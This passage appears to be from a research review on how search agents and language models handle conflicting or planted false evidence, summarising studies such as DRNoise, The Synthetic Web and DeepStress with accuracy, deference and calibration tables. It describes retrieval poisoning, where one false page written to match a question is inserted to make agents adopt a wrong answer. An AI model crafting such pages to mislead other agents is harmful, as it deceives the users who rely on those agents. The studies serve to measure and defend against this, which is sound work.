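| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

The two reports were otherwise equally good, so the sources' track records were a sensible basis for choosing between them. Nearly all these models could identify the more reliable source, but their use of that information ranged from complete to none. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record but never changed its answer because of it.

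Models show similar gaps between recognizing and using information in other tests. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was and found little connection between the ratings and the win rates. In HoH, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes recognized that a passage was outdated but still gave a harmful answer. Asking a model whether a source is reliable is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will rely on that source.

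Most of these scenarios have no single correct answer, so a high number in the table is not a general measure of good judgment. The numbers also depend on the set-up. For example, GPT-6 Sol's choices appear unaffected by whether reports come from separate observations, but in another comparison, where two speakers either shared one observation or had one each, this difference changed its choice by 42 points.

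Zhang, Jiang and Lu discuss the effect of repetition in detail for only one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and it was small. Repeating a report changed the model's choice by 2 points, and having another person pass it on changed it by 6. A report based on a separate observation changed it by 59. These results look much better than those of Schuster and colleagues, but the two tests used models of different ages, different forms of evidence and different ways of answering, so it's too early to conclude that newer models have overcome the problem.

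Order changed the same model's choice by 44 points but had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K2.6. It also influenced the five models in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a thesis on checking medical claims and news rumours against one or two documents. Those models often reversed their verdicts when the researcher flipped a document's stance.

### When memory takes part

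A document's agreement with the model's memory is harder to study alongside these other cues because researchers usually design their tests to exclude it. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, and Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the text provided. When models answer real questions, the effect of memory can't be separated from the effects of the other cues in this way.

On FaithEval, GPT-4o mini answered 31% of the questions correctly from memory and 21% when it also had all the documents in one prompt. The altered documents must have led it to abandon some correct answers. Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models updated facts that contradicted what they had learned, then asked questions that took several steps of reasoning. The models often failed to take in the new facts,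 and even when they did, they made mistakes in the reasoning that followed.

Users may not notice either kind of mistake, because models seldom mention the conflict. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three contradictory statements in long documents and found that models almost always picked one without expressing any uncertainty.

### Telling or training a model to weigh sources

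Instructions can change which cues influence a model. Zhang, Jiang and Lu rewrote their scenarios in stages for three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts at the end raised the effect of a source's record from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both models. The record still had no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but the rule made its answers depend more on whether reports came from separate observations.

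Instructions were less effective against repetition. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to the ranking they had followed before the text was repeated.

Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a table from a government source conflicted with one that had no source, and by 78% when it conflicted with one from social media. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the model had not simply learned which sources to favour. But the test used the same kind of table and question as the training,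 and a copied claim on the web is rarely an exact copy.

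## Adding one false page to a searchable collection

Tests that give a model a fixed set of documents can't show whether it would check a doubtful claim, because the model can't look for more evidence. To find out, researchers give an agent a search tool and a closed collection of documents. They record how well it answers a set of questions, add one false page to the collection, and ask the same questions again.

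### The paired design

Each question has two conditions. In the clean condition, the collection contains enough true documents to work out the gold answer. In the noisy condition, it contains the same documents plus one that gives a false answer. The question, the prompt and the search tool stay the same, so any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the added page:

effect of the false page = clean accuracy − noisy accuracy

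SEAL-0 has no clean condition, so its scores can't be used for this calculation. The paired design also works for agents that write whole reports, as in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026).

An agent may answer the same question differently on two runs even when nothing has changed, so researchers repeat the runs or count only the wrong answers that match the planted answer. The false page may also push a true document out of the search results, which matters little when a search returns ten results but more when it returns five.

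### An invented web with a false article on top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles in total. Each world has 19 or 20 websites that report on its events. Because the events are fictional, a model can't have learned about them in training. As a further check, the researchers tested each question on a strong model without a search tool and removed those it answered correctly, which left 587 questions.

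Even the clean condition contains false information. Shah and Ozgur made 43% of the websites unreliable and wrote invented claims into some of the articles. In the noisy condition, they added one more false article, tailored to the question, and put it at the top of the agent's first search results.

One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under a fictional law on the use of autonomous agents in financial markets. At least four articles, on several kinds of website, give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The added article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and claims that the lower figure comes from an early draft of the law. This gives an agent a reason to dismiss the true articles if it reads them afterward.

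GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

A search returns ten results, each with a title, snippet and website name, and the agent can open any article. It can use tools for up to 100 rounds, far more than it normally needs. The prompt tells it to be sceptical, warns that some articles may contain errors or fabrications, and recommends comparing several sources.

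Each model answered every question ten times in each condition. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question, counting both searches and opened articles.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Tool calls, clean | Tool calls, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

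GPT-5's accuracy fell by 47 points, or 72% of its score in the clean condition. o3 lost 65% of its clean score, and GPT-4o lost 86%. Shah and Ozgur also tested o4-mini and o1-mini, but they almost never used the search tool and scored close to zero in both conditions, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of a false page.

The models hardly changed how much they searched when the false article was present. GPT-5 made only 0.16 more tool calls per question, although two articles that give different penalties are a good reason to look for a third. GPT-4o averaged about one call, so it must usually have searched once and answered from the snippets without opening any articles.

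More searching didn't always help either. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong.

The agents also stated how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100%. Shah and Ozgur compare confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error. They sort the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is zero when accuracy equals average confidence in every group, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

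GPT-5 lost most of its accuracy in the noisy condition, and its calibration error rose from 0.298 in the clean condition to 0.641. If it was overconfident in every group, its average confidence fell only slightly, from about 95% to 82%.

People using the same search tool did much better. On 50 questions from one world, they scored 98% in the clean condition and 93% in the noisy one. They had received a similar warning that some articles might be plausible but false.

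These human scores are rough. No whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 93%, so that score may be an average over several people. Each question also appeared twice, once per condition, so someone who saw the clean version first may have remembered the answer. Shah and Ozgur present the scores only as a check that the questions can be answered, and the scores are sufficient for that. GPT-5 scored far below people even in the clean condition, which suggests that it also had trouble with these worlds for reasons unrelated to the added article.

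Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat the top search result as the most trustworthy. Their experiment can't confirm this because they always put the false article first. They would also need to try it in fifth or tenth place. The drop could come from the article's position, its criticism of the true figure, or how closely it matches the question.

### True records against a ready-made answer

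*DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the paired design with newer models and a different kind of evidence. In each of its 100 tasks, no true document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from business records such as delivery logs, staff lists and ledgers. The false page states a wrong answer outright.

One task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. The candidates are Brindle Components, Orison Fabrication and Tern Alloy. The gold answer is Brindle Components.

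The agent can reach this answer through either of two chains of records. The first begins with a directory that gives each supplier a code (V-73 for Brindle, V-18 for Orison). Other records list when each supplier's certification expires, which supplier each shipment belongs to, and when the shipments were due and arrived. The agent has to match the codes across these records and rule out any supplier that fails either condition.

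The second chain leads to the same answer through different documents. It starts with a table of payment accounts, which lists AC-204 as Brindle and AC-771 as Orison, and continues with payment, certification and gate records. Because there are two chains, the gold answer doesn't depend on trusting any single document.

The false page is a short review in an invented trade publication. It names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that held a current certification and delivered all three March shipments on time. The review repeats the wording of the question almost exactly and gives no supporting records.

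The 100 tasks cover ten kinds of work, including choosing a date, ranking three candidates, adding up costs and deciding whether a statement is true. For each task, Nie and colleagues wrote an average of 16.5 true records (1,650 in total) and one false page. They mixed the records and false pages into a larger background collection from BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-collection test by Chen and colleagues.

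Every model uses the same harness, with one search tool that returns roughly the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The model can search up to 100 times. A program then compares its final answer with the gold answer and the planted false one, so the scores don't depend on an auto-rater.

Accuracy alone can't show why an agent failed. It might have been unable to solve the task in the first place, or it might have made an unrelated mistake. Nie and colleagues therefore also report conditional deference:

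conditional deference = tasks solved in the clean condition and answered with the planted false answer in the noisy one ÷ tasks solved in the clean condition

In one run, for example, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition. In the noisy condition, it gave the planted answer on 68 of those, so its conditional deference was 84.0%. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop in points | Conditional deference |
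|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

A small drop in accuracy can make a model look robust when it had few correct answers to lose. Qwen3-32B had the smallest drop, but it solved only about 13 tasks without the false page, and it gave the planted answer on most of those once the page was added. GPT-5.4 similarly had a smaller drop than Gemini 3.5 Flash despite a higher conditional deference, because Gemini started with more correct answers.

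The false page was not pinned to the top of the results in this test, yet the drops were still larger than in *The Synthetic Web*. A false page can therefore do this much damage without a guaranteed first place, although one that repeats the question's wording will naturally rank well. GPT-5.4 retrieved the false page in every noisy run.

The damage extended beyond calculations. In the run with 81 clean successes, GPT-5.4 solved eight of the ten text-lookup tasks in the clean condition and none in the noisy one. It did best on ranking tasks, where it kept five correct answers out of ten. It kept four out of ten on the yes-or-no tasks, where any mistake counts as deference because the planted answer is the only possible wrong one.

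Adding any page that resembles the question, even a true one, might cause some of the drop. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding true pages that answer a slightly different question. For example, one question asks for the official winner of the Best Picture award, and an added page correctly names the film that the presenters first announced.

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, but accuracy rose by nine points in one combination. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used the added pages as clues.

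These drops are much smaller than those in DRNoise, though the questions and models were different. One likely reason is that an agent can reject a true page about a different question by rereading its own question carefully. Rereading doesn't help when a false page answers the agent's exact question, so the agent has to find other evidence against the page.

### Finding a refutation and using it

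An agent can give the planted answer because it never found evidence against it, or because it found the evidence and didn't act on it. Nie and colleagues separate the two with a short formula. A run obtains a refutation if the records it retrieves contradict the false answer. In the supplier task, a record of a late Orison shipment would be enough. The share of runs that end in the false answer is

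d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

where *r* is the share of runs that obtain a refutation, δ₀ is the share of runs without a refutation that give the false answer, and δ₁ is the same share for runs with one.

Searching more can raise *r*. Suppose each search has at least a probability *s* of returning a refutation, even if all the earlier ones failed to. The probability that *m* searches return at least one is then at least

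1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If *s* is 0.2, two searches give at least a 36% chance of finding a refutation and five give at least 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so an agent that stops after two misses much of the benefit. But even an agent that always finds a refutation will give the false answer in a share δ₁ of its runs, so the benefit of more searching also depends on how readily the agent changes its answer.

Three of GPT-5.4's runs illustrate the difference. Nie and colleagues picked them as examples, so they don't show how common each problem is.

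The first task asks for a code name. The agent searched twice, and both searches returned the false page and the same four records, which neither supported nor contradicted it. The agent then stopped searching and gave the false code name, Silver Larch. In the clean condition, it searched four times and correctly answered Blue Heron.

In the second task, the agent had to find a branch whose battery storage was online in June. It retrieved a record that listed the false branch's battery as under maintenance, but named that branch anyway.

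The third task is another supplier question. By its seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions, and it had learned that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06. It searched twice more, saw the late delivery again, and answered Rook Machining. It searched nine times, compared with five in the clean condition, so too little searching can't explain the failure.

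Nie and colleagues looked at what GPT-5.4 had retrieved in the run with 81 clean successes to see which problem was more common. GPT-5.4 had a complete chain if it had retrieved every document in at least one of the task's two chains.

| GPT-5.4, 100 tasks | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81 | 12 |
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Runs that retrieved at least one true record | 100 | 100 |
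| Runs that retrieved a complete chain | 45 | 16 |

The agent always found some true records, but it searched less when the false page was present and collected a complete chain about a third as often. It failed 88 times in the noisy condition, and in 87 of those runs it gave exactly the planted answer. It had only part of a chain in 77 of the 87 and a complete chain in the other ten. Nie and colleagues conclude that the agent's main problem is stopping too early.

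Shopping agents also tend to stop searching early. In *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests agents that buy products online, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 of the hardest tasks at its high setting. In each one, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results and never reached the best one.

The counts from DRNoise also point to a second problem. GPT-5.4 collected a complete chain in 16 noisy runs and gave the false answer in ten of them, or 62.5%. Without a complete chain, it gave the false answer in 77 of 84 runs, or 92%. Using a complete chain as a stand-in for a refutation, the formula gives

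d = 0.84 × 0.917 + 0.16 × 0.625 ≈ 0.87

If these rates held, an agent that always collected a complete chain would still give the false answer more than 60% of the time. Sixteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, and an incomplete chain can also contain a refutation, as in the battery example. But the ten failures look less like a minor exception when counted out of those 16 runs.

A complete chain isn't always necessary either. In the clean condition, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly but collected a complete chain in only 45, so it got at least 36 right without one. It may have combined records from both chains, ruled out the other candidates or guessed. With the false page present, it rarely answered correctly from similar evidence.

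Besides the shorter searches, the limit of five documents per search may have contributed to the incomplete chains. Whenever the false page appeared, it left room for at most four records.

Nie and colleagues then removed the search step by putting all the records from both chains into a single prompt. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks. When they added the false page to the same prompt, the model solved 91 and gave the planted answer on only eight.

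This result fits their view that GPT-5.4 can usually settle the conflict once it has all the evidence, but the gap between eight false answers in 100 and ten in 16 is large. The single prompt gave the model both chains together, with no unrelated documents between them. During a search, the records arrive in separate batches, and the false page may appear before any of them and again in later results. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from keeping track of scattered evidence, which extra searches alone would not solve.

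The number of searches fell by more than a third in DRNoise, while tool use in *The Synthetic Web* stayed almost the same, probably because the tasks differ. Working out an answer from records in DRNoise takes several searches, and a page that states the answer seems to make the rest unnecessary. In *The Synthetic Web*, true articles can also state the answer, so an agent may stop early with or without the false page.

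### Telling the agent to check

If the agent can solve the task but stops too soon, an instruction to verify its answer might help. Nie and colleagues tried three such instructions on GPT-5.4 in the noisy condition and changed nothing else.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84.0% |
| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28% | 69.1% |
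| Check any answer stated in a summary against the underlying records, and trust the records if they conflict | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records, and trust them over any summary | 64% | 21.0% |

The general instruction recovered 16 of the 69 lost correct answers. It worked well on the code-name task, where the agent searched ten times instead of two, noticed that the summary conflicted with the records, and answered correctly. But the agent still gave the planted answer on more than two-thirds of the tasks it had solved in the clean condition. Because the false page supports the false answer, an agent can follow this instruction exactly by checking its answer against that page.

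The second instruction worked much better because it names the kind of document to distrust. Nie and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a prompt could achieve, since a user would not normally know what the false page looks like. The result still shows that GPT-5.4 can find and use the records through the same search tool, so its low score without instructions is due more to how it searches than to what it can do.

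The rule might do harm when a summary is correct, as many on the web are, because the records behind it may be out of date or missing. Nie and colleagues tested the instructions only with a false page present, so the scores don't show how many searches the rule would add or how many correct answers it would prevent when the summary is right.

General warnings have had mixed results in other tests too. The agents in *The Synthetic Web* lost most of their accuracy even though their prompt told them to be sceptical and compare sources. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on product recommendations. A cautionary prompt made Claude Opus 4.8 much less likely to endorse an invented brand but made little difference to GPT-5.6-sol.

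To counter the true but misplaced pages in *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the exact question in mind and state what each piece of evidence supports. The share of answers taken from the added pages fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, again a partial improvement.

### Changing the source and the search method

The trade review might have misled GPT-5.4 because it looked professional. Nie and colleagues rewrote it as an anonymous, hedged forum post and as an official audit report with a reference number, keeping the false answer the same.

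| False answer appears in | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous forum post | 35% | 54.3% |
| A trade publication's review | 12% | 84.0% |
| An official audit report | 12% | 82.7% |

GPT-5.4 gave the forum post's answer less often, but still did so on more than half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The audit report was no more persuasive than the trade review. Authority had less effect here than the tests by Schuster and colleagues might suggest. Most models in those tests ranked institutions clearly above individuals, but the two sources made equally direct claims. Here the forum post competed with records that never stated an answer, which may be why the agent accepted it.

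The false page did more harm when the search method was poor at finding records. With the word-matching method BM25, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition. In the noisy condition, it solved none and gave the planted answer on all 23. BM25 found the false page for all of these tasks, probably because the page shares many words with the question. Terse records full of codes share few, so a search engine that matches words can rank a page written to answer the question above the evidence that would disprove it.

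### When the truth is just as easy to read

A fair objection to DRNoise's design is that an agent that accepts the false answer may be making a reasonable bet. The agent can read that answer in one sentence, but has to piece the true one together from records that never state it. People often rely on ordinary evidence such as a trade publication's review without checking the delivery logs, and doing the same fails here because the researchers planted the page.

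Nie and colleagues tested how much this imbalance matters. They replaced one of the two chains with a true report that stated the correct answer as plainly as the false page stated the wrong one. The true reports came from other invented outlets, in forms such as a regional news item or an analyst's note. The agent could now find one direct true report, one direct false page and one chain of records supporting the true report.

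Noisy accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, and conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. Much of the original drop therefore came from the lack of a plain statement of the truth in the collection. A collection without one is an especially hard case, so scores from the standard version of DRNoise are weak evidence of performance on questions that reliable pages answer directly.

The remaining failures are harder to excuse, because GPT-5.4 could have used the records to decide between the true and false reports. It gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved in the clean condition (36%), which is only somewhat better than the roughly 50% expected from an agent that retrieved both reports and picked one at random. It retrieved the true report in 98 of the 100 runs, so few of these failures can be due to not finding it.

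The objection also applies less to *The Synthetic Web*. In the penalty example, at least four articles state the true figure outright, and GPT-4o would have found several of them with one more search. GPT-5 opened some of them but still chose the false article, which had the advantages of coming first and explaining why the others were supposedly wrong.

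## Degraded sources and the option of not answering

Like SEAL-0, most of the influential tests give a model no credit for saying "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten of them and finds only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Under such scoring, a model with a 5% chance of being right should still guess, because a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns none.

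Accuracy becomes a less useful measure as the evidence gets worse. If every page is false and the model has no knowledge of its own, the best it can do is decline to answer, but it then gets the same accuracy score as a model that repeated the false pages. The difference matters to users, who may act on a wrong answer but will probably look elsewhere after a refusal.

### Controlling the quality of every page

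Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replace the agent's search engine with a program that writes the results. For each search, Gemma-4 31B, an open-weight Google model, produces a single document of about 100 words in response to the query. The researchers control three properties of the document:

- Trustworthiness is whether the source looks credible. An untrustworthy document has a web address from a list of fake and misleading sites, and it reads like clickbait.
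- Relevance is whether the document is about the query.
- Factuality is whether its claims are true.

For a query about Debussy's use of orchestral color, the untrustworthy document began "OMG you won't believe" but was factually accurate. The irrelevant one described a siege of Sparta in 272 BC. The false one called Debussy a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

Each property has its own probability, so at 50% factuality each new document has an even chance of being true. Rousseau and colleagues lowered one property at a time to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%, which made seven scenarios including a fully reliable one. They ran 12 systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. Agents could search up to 100 times per question.

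Most of the systems are small, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest agents of late 2026 would perform. Six use OpenAI's GPT-5-nano or GPT-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other six use open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Annotators checked 50 of the documents and agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% of the time for factuality. Nearly all the factuality disagreements were about documents meant to be true, so even the fully reliable condition probably contains some errors.

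### A score that depends on the evidence

Rousseau and colleagues sort each run into one of five outcomes. The agent can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, abstain, run out of searches, or stop without a properly marked final answer. Their reliability-aware score then gives:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − ρ for abstaining or running out of searches
- 0 for an incorrect or missing answer

Here ρ measures how reliable the documents were:

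ρ = share trustworthy × share relevant × share factual

If all the documents are relevant and look trustworthy but half are false, then ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and abstaining earns half a point. The table applies this scoring to two systems' published results in that scenario.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 218 | 68 | 114 | 54.5% | 0.63 |
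| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 220 | 105 | 75 | 55.0% | 0.68 |

GPT-5-mini's score is (220 + 0.5 × 105) / 400 ≈ 0.68. The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini gave 39 fewer wrong answers, and only the reliability-aware score reflects this.

The formula also implies that answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is greater than 1 − ρ. With fully reliable documents, any guess is worth making. In the half-false scenario, the agent should be more than 50% sure before answering, and when ρ is zero, an uncertain answer is never better than abstaining. The agent doesn't know ρ, so it has to judge the quality of the evidence from the documents.

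### How agents responded to bad pages

As document quality fell from 100% to 0%, average accuracy dropped from 0.66 to 0.30, while the average reliability-aware score dropped only from 0.66 to 0.60. The 0% figures are averages of three scenarios, one for each property. Many of the lost correct answers therefore became abstentions or unfinished searches instead of errors.

The 0.60 may be too high. When ρ is zero, the score is the share of runs that didn't end in a wrong or missing answer, and this share is about 0.55 in the detailed outcomes that Rousseau and colleagues publish. The mismatch is mostly in the GPT-5 models. Even at 0.55, the score falls much less than accuracy does.

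The next table shows how often seven of the systems gave a wrong answer when all the documents had the same fault.

| System | Reliable | Untrustworthy | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 19.5% | 21.0% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| SpiqaDR | 30.5% | 29.8% | 52.2% | 79.8% |
| AutoRefine | 14.4% | 16.0% | 31.1% | 65.0% |
| DR-Tulu | 28.4% | 20.5% | 33.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 19.5% | 23.0% | 37.2% | 45.2% |
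| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 15.0% | 15.5% | 24.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 3.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 8.2% |

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, answered 80.2% of the questions correctly with reliable documents and 79.0% when every document looked like clickbait from a fake news site. It never abstained in the second case. Ignoring the warning signs barely lowered its accuracy because the clickbait was true. Doing so would be riskier on the web, where such pages are more often wrong.

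GPT-5-mini's behavior did change with the quality of the documents. At low effort, it abstained on 14.0% of questions with reliable documents, 22.5% with untrustworthy ones and 45.0% with false ones. At high effort, it rarely abstained and kept searching instead. It ran out of searches on 32.0% of questions even with reliable documents, and on 62.7% with untrustworthy ones.

Eleven of the 12 systems gave more wrong answers with false documents than with irrelevant ones. Unlike an irrelevant page, a false page contains an answer that a system can copy. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent, abstained on 38.0% of questions when the documents were irrelevant and on 15.2% when they were false.

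Agents sometimes answered even after noticing that their sources were faulty. When every document was irrelevant, SpiqaDR mentioned the problem in nearly 80% of the reasoning steps sampled from BrowseComp-Plus runs and in almost all of those from HotpotQA. It still gave wrong answers to more than half the questions.

### Right answers from false documents

When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It must have answered mostly from memory, since it scored 65.5% on the same questions without any search tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, where no system could answer more than about 2% of the questions from memory, accuracy with false documents was close to zero.

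Search-R1 relied less on its memory. It answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without searching, but at most 21% when its searches returned only false pages. The false pages must have made it miss some questions that it could answer correctly without searching.

Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone using HotpotQA to test search agents should also measure what the models know without search. The reliability-aware score doesn't remove the need for this check, because it gives full credit for a correct answer whether the model found it by searching or already knew it.

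The half-false scenario on BrowseComp-Plus is a better test of weighing evidence. The true documents draw on the same facts, whereas the false ones aren't designed to agree with each other, so an agent that searches several times can look for the answer that recurs. This is easier than resisting the false documents in RAMDocs, which all give the same wrong answer. The scenario also differs from ordinary search because the agent sees only one document at a time.

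### Searching for answers that don't exist

Every DeepStress question has an answer, even if the documents obscure it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that no search can answer. Its test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions fall into three groups, and the researchers matched each question with answerable ones of similar length and subject.

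| Why it has no answer | Unanswerable question | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on the unanswerable ones, the share of responses that correctly withheld an answer fell from about 54% to 48%. For example, a search for the capital of Georgia will bring up both Tbilisi and Atlanta, and a model that finds either may not notice that it needed to ask which Georgia the user meant.

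One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the average drop, having fallen from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. All nine date from 2025 or earlier.

Xie and colleagues use the term over-searching for searches that add cost without improving the result. They measure it with tokens per correctness, which divides the total cost of all the responses by the number of correct ones, counting a justified abstention as correct:

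cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

For OpenAI's o4-mini, overall accuracy rose from 57.4% without search to 60.9% with up to three searches. Allowing 19 searches gave 60.1% and nearly doubled the cost per correct response, calculated with weights that reflect typical prices. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the full range of search limits.

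Rousseau and colleagues use the same cost formula. In their tests, the average cost per correct answer rose from 18,100 to 75,700 as document quality fell to zero. Dividing the cost by the reliability-aware score instead gave a smaller rise, to 36,900, because that score gives some credit for cautious behaviour.

Models keep searching partly because few pages state that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when they found just documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when they found just documents indicating there was none. But documents indicating there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions.

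This contrast may arise partly because questions with such warnings are easier to recognize as unanswerable. When the researchers added ten artificial warning documents per question to the collection, abstention rose by less than four points, perhaps because the search tool ranked the warnings too low.

Changing the prompt worked better. Telling models that abstaining was an acceptable response raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%. Some failures to abstain therefore result from how the models interpret the task.

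### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

An agent can also answer and state its confidence, which is useful only if that confidence is higher when the agent is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. An agent that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to believe.

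In *The Synthetic Web*, GPT-5's confidence stayed high even after a false article had sharply reduced its accuracy. Newer models are also overconfident on hard searches. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 544 questions in which each clue had many candidates.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35% |
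| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.3% | 35% |

The calibration errors are approximate because some models left out the confidence figure. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but had a larger calibration error than either Claude model, so a model that finds more correct answers doesn't necessarily give more reliable confidence figures.

A model's stated confidence can help in choosing among its answers even when that confidence is inflated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, but the answer with the highest stated confidence was right 24.6% of the time. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 38.3% of the questions, so choosing by confidence found a correct answer for nearly two-thirds of the questions where one was available.

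Agents' calibration also depends on when they report their confidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B reported an average confidence of 77% halfway through its searches, although only 31% of them succeeded. By the end, its average had fallen to 65%, closer to its success rate but still about twice as high. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that small agents were better calibrated when asked for their confidence after the last search than after they had written an answer.

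Searching can make a model overconfident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a 3-billion-parameter model got wrong both with and without search. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% from memory, 90% with search and 95% after training to use search. On mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers. A search nearly always returns something, so it rarely fails visibly as code can.

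*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that conflicting passages hardly lowered the confidence of two small models, though they should have. The models received a correct passage either alone or with two passages that contradicted it, and their calibration was much worse with the contradictions. Adding irrelevant passages even made the models more confident.

These effects may not hold for every task. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports that search sometimes worsened calibration in forecasting, but cites earlier work in which search improved it on general questions. Xu and colleagues improved calibration by training a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for high confidence when it was right and penalties for high confidence when it was wrong. Its calibration error was 0.178, compared with 0.518 after ordinary training, and it was just as accurate.

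### Rewarding agents that give up

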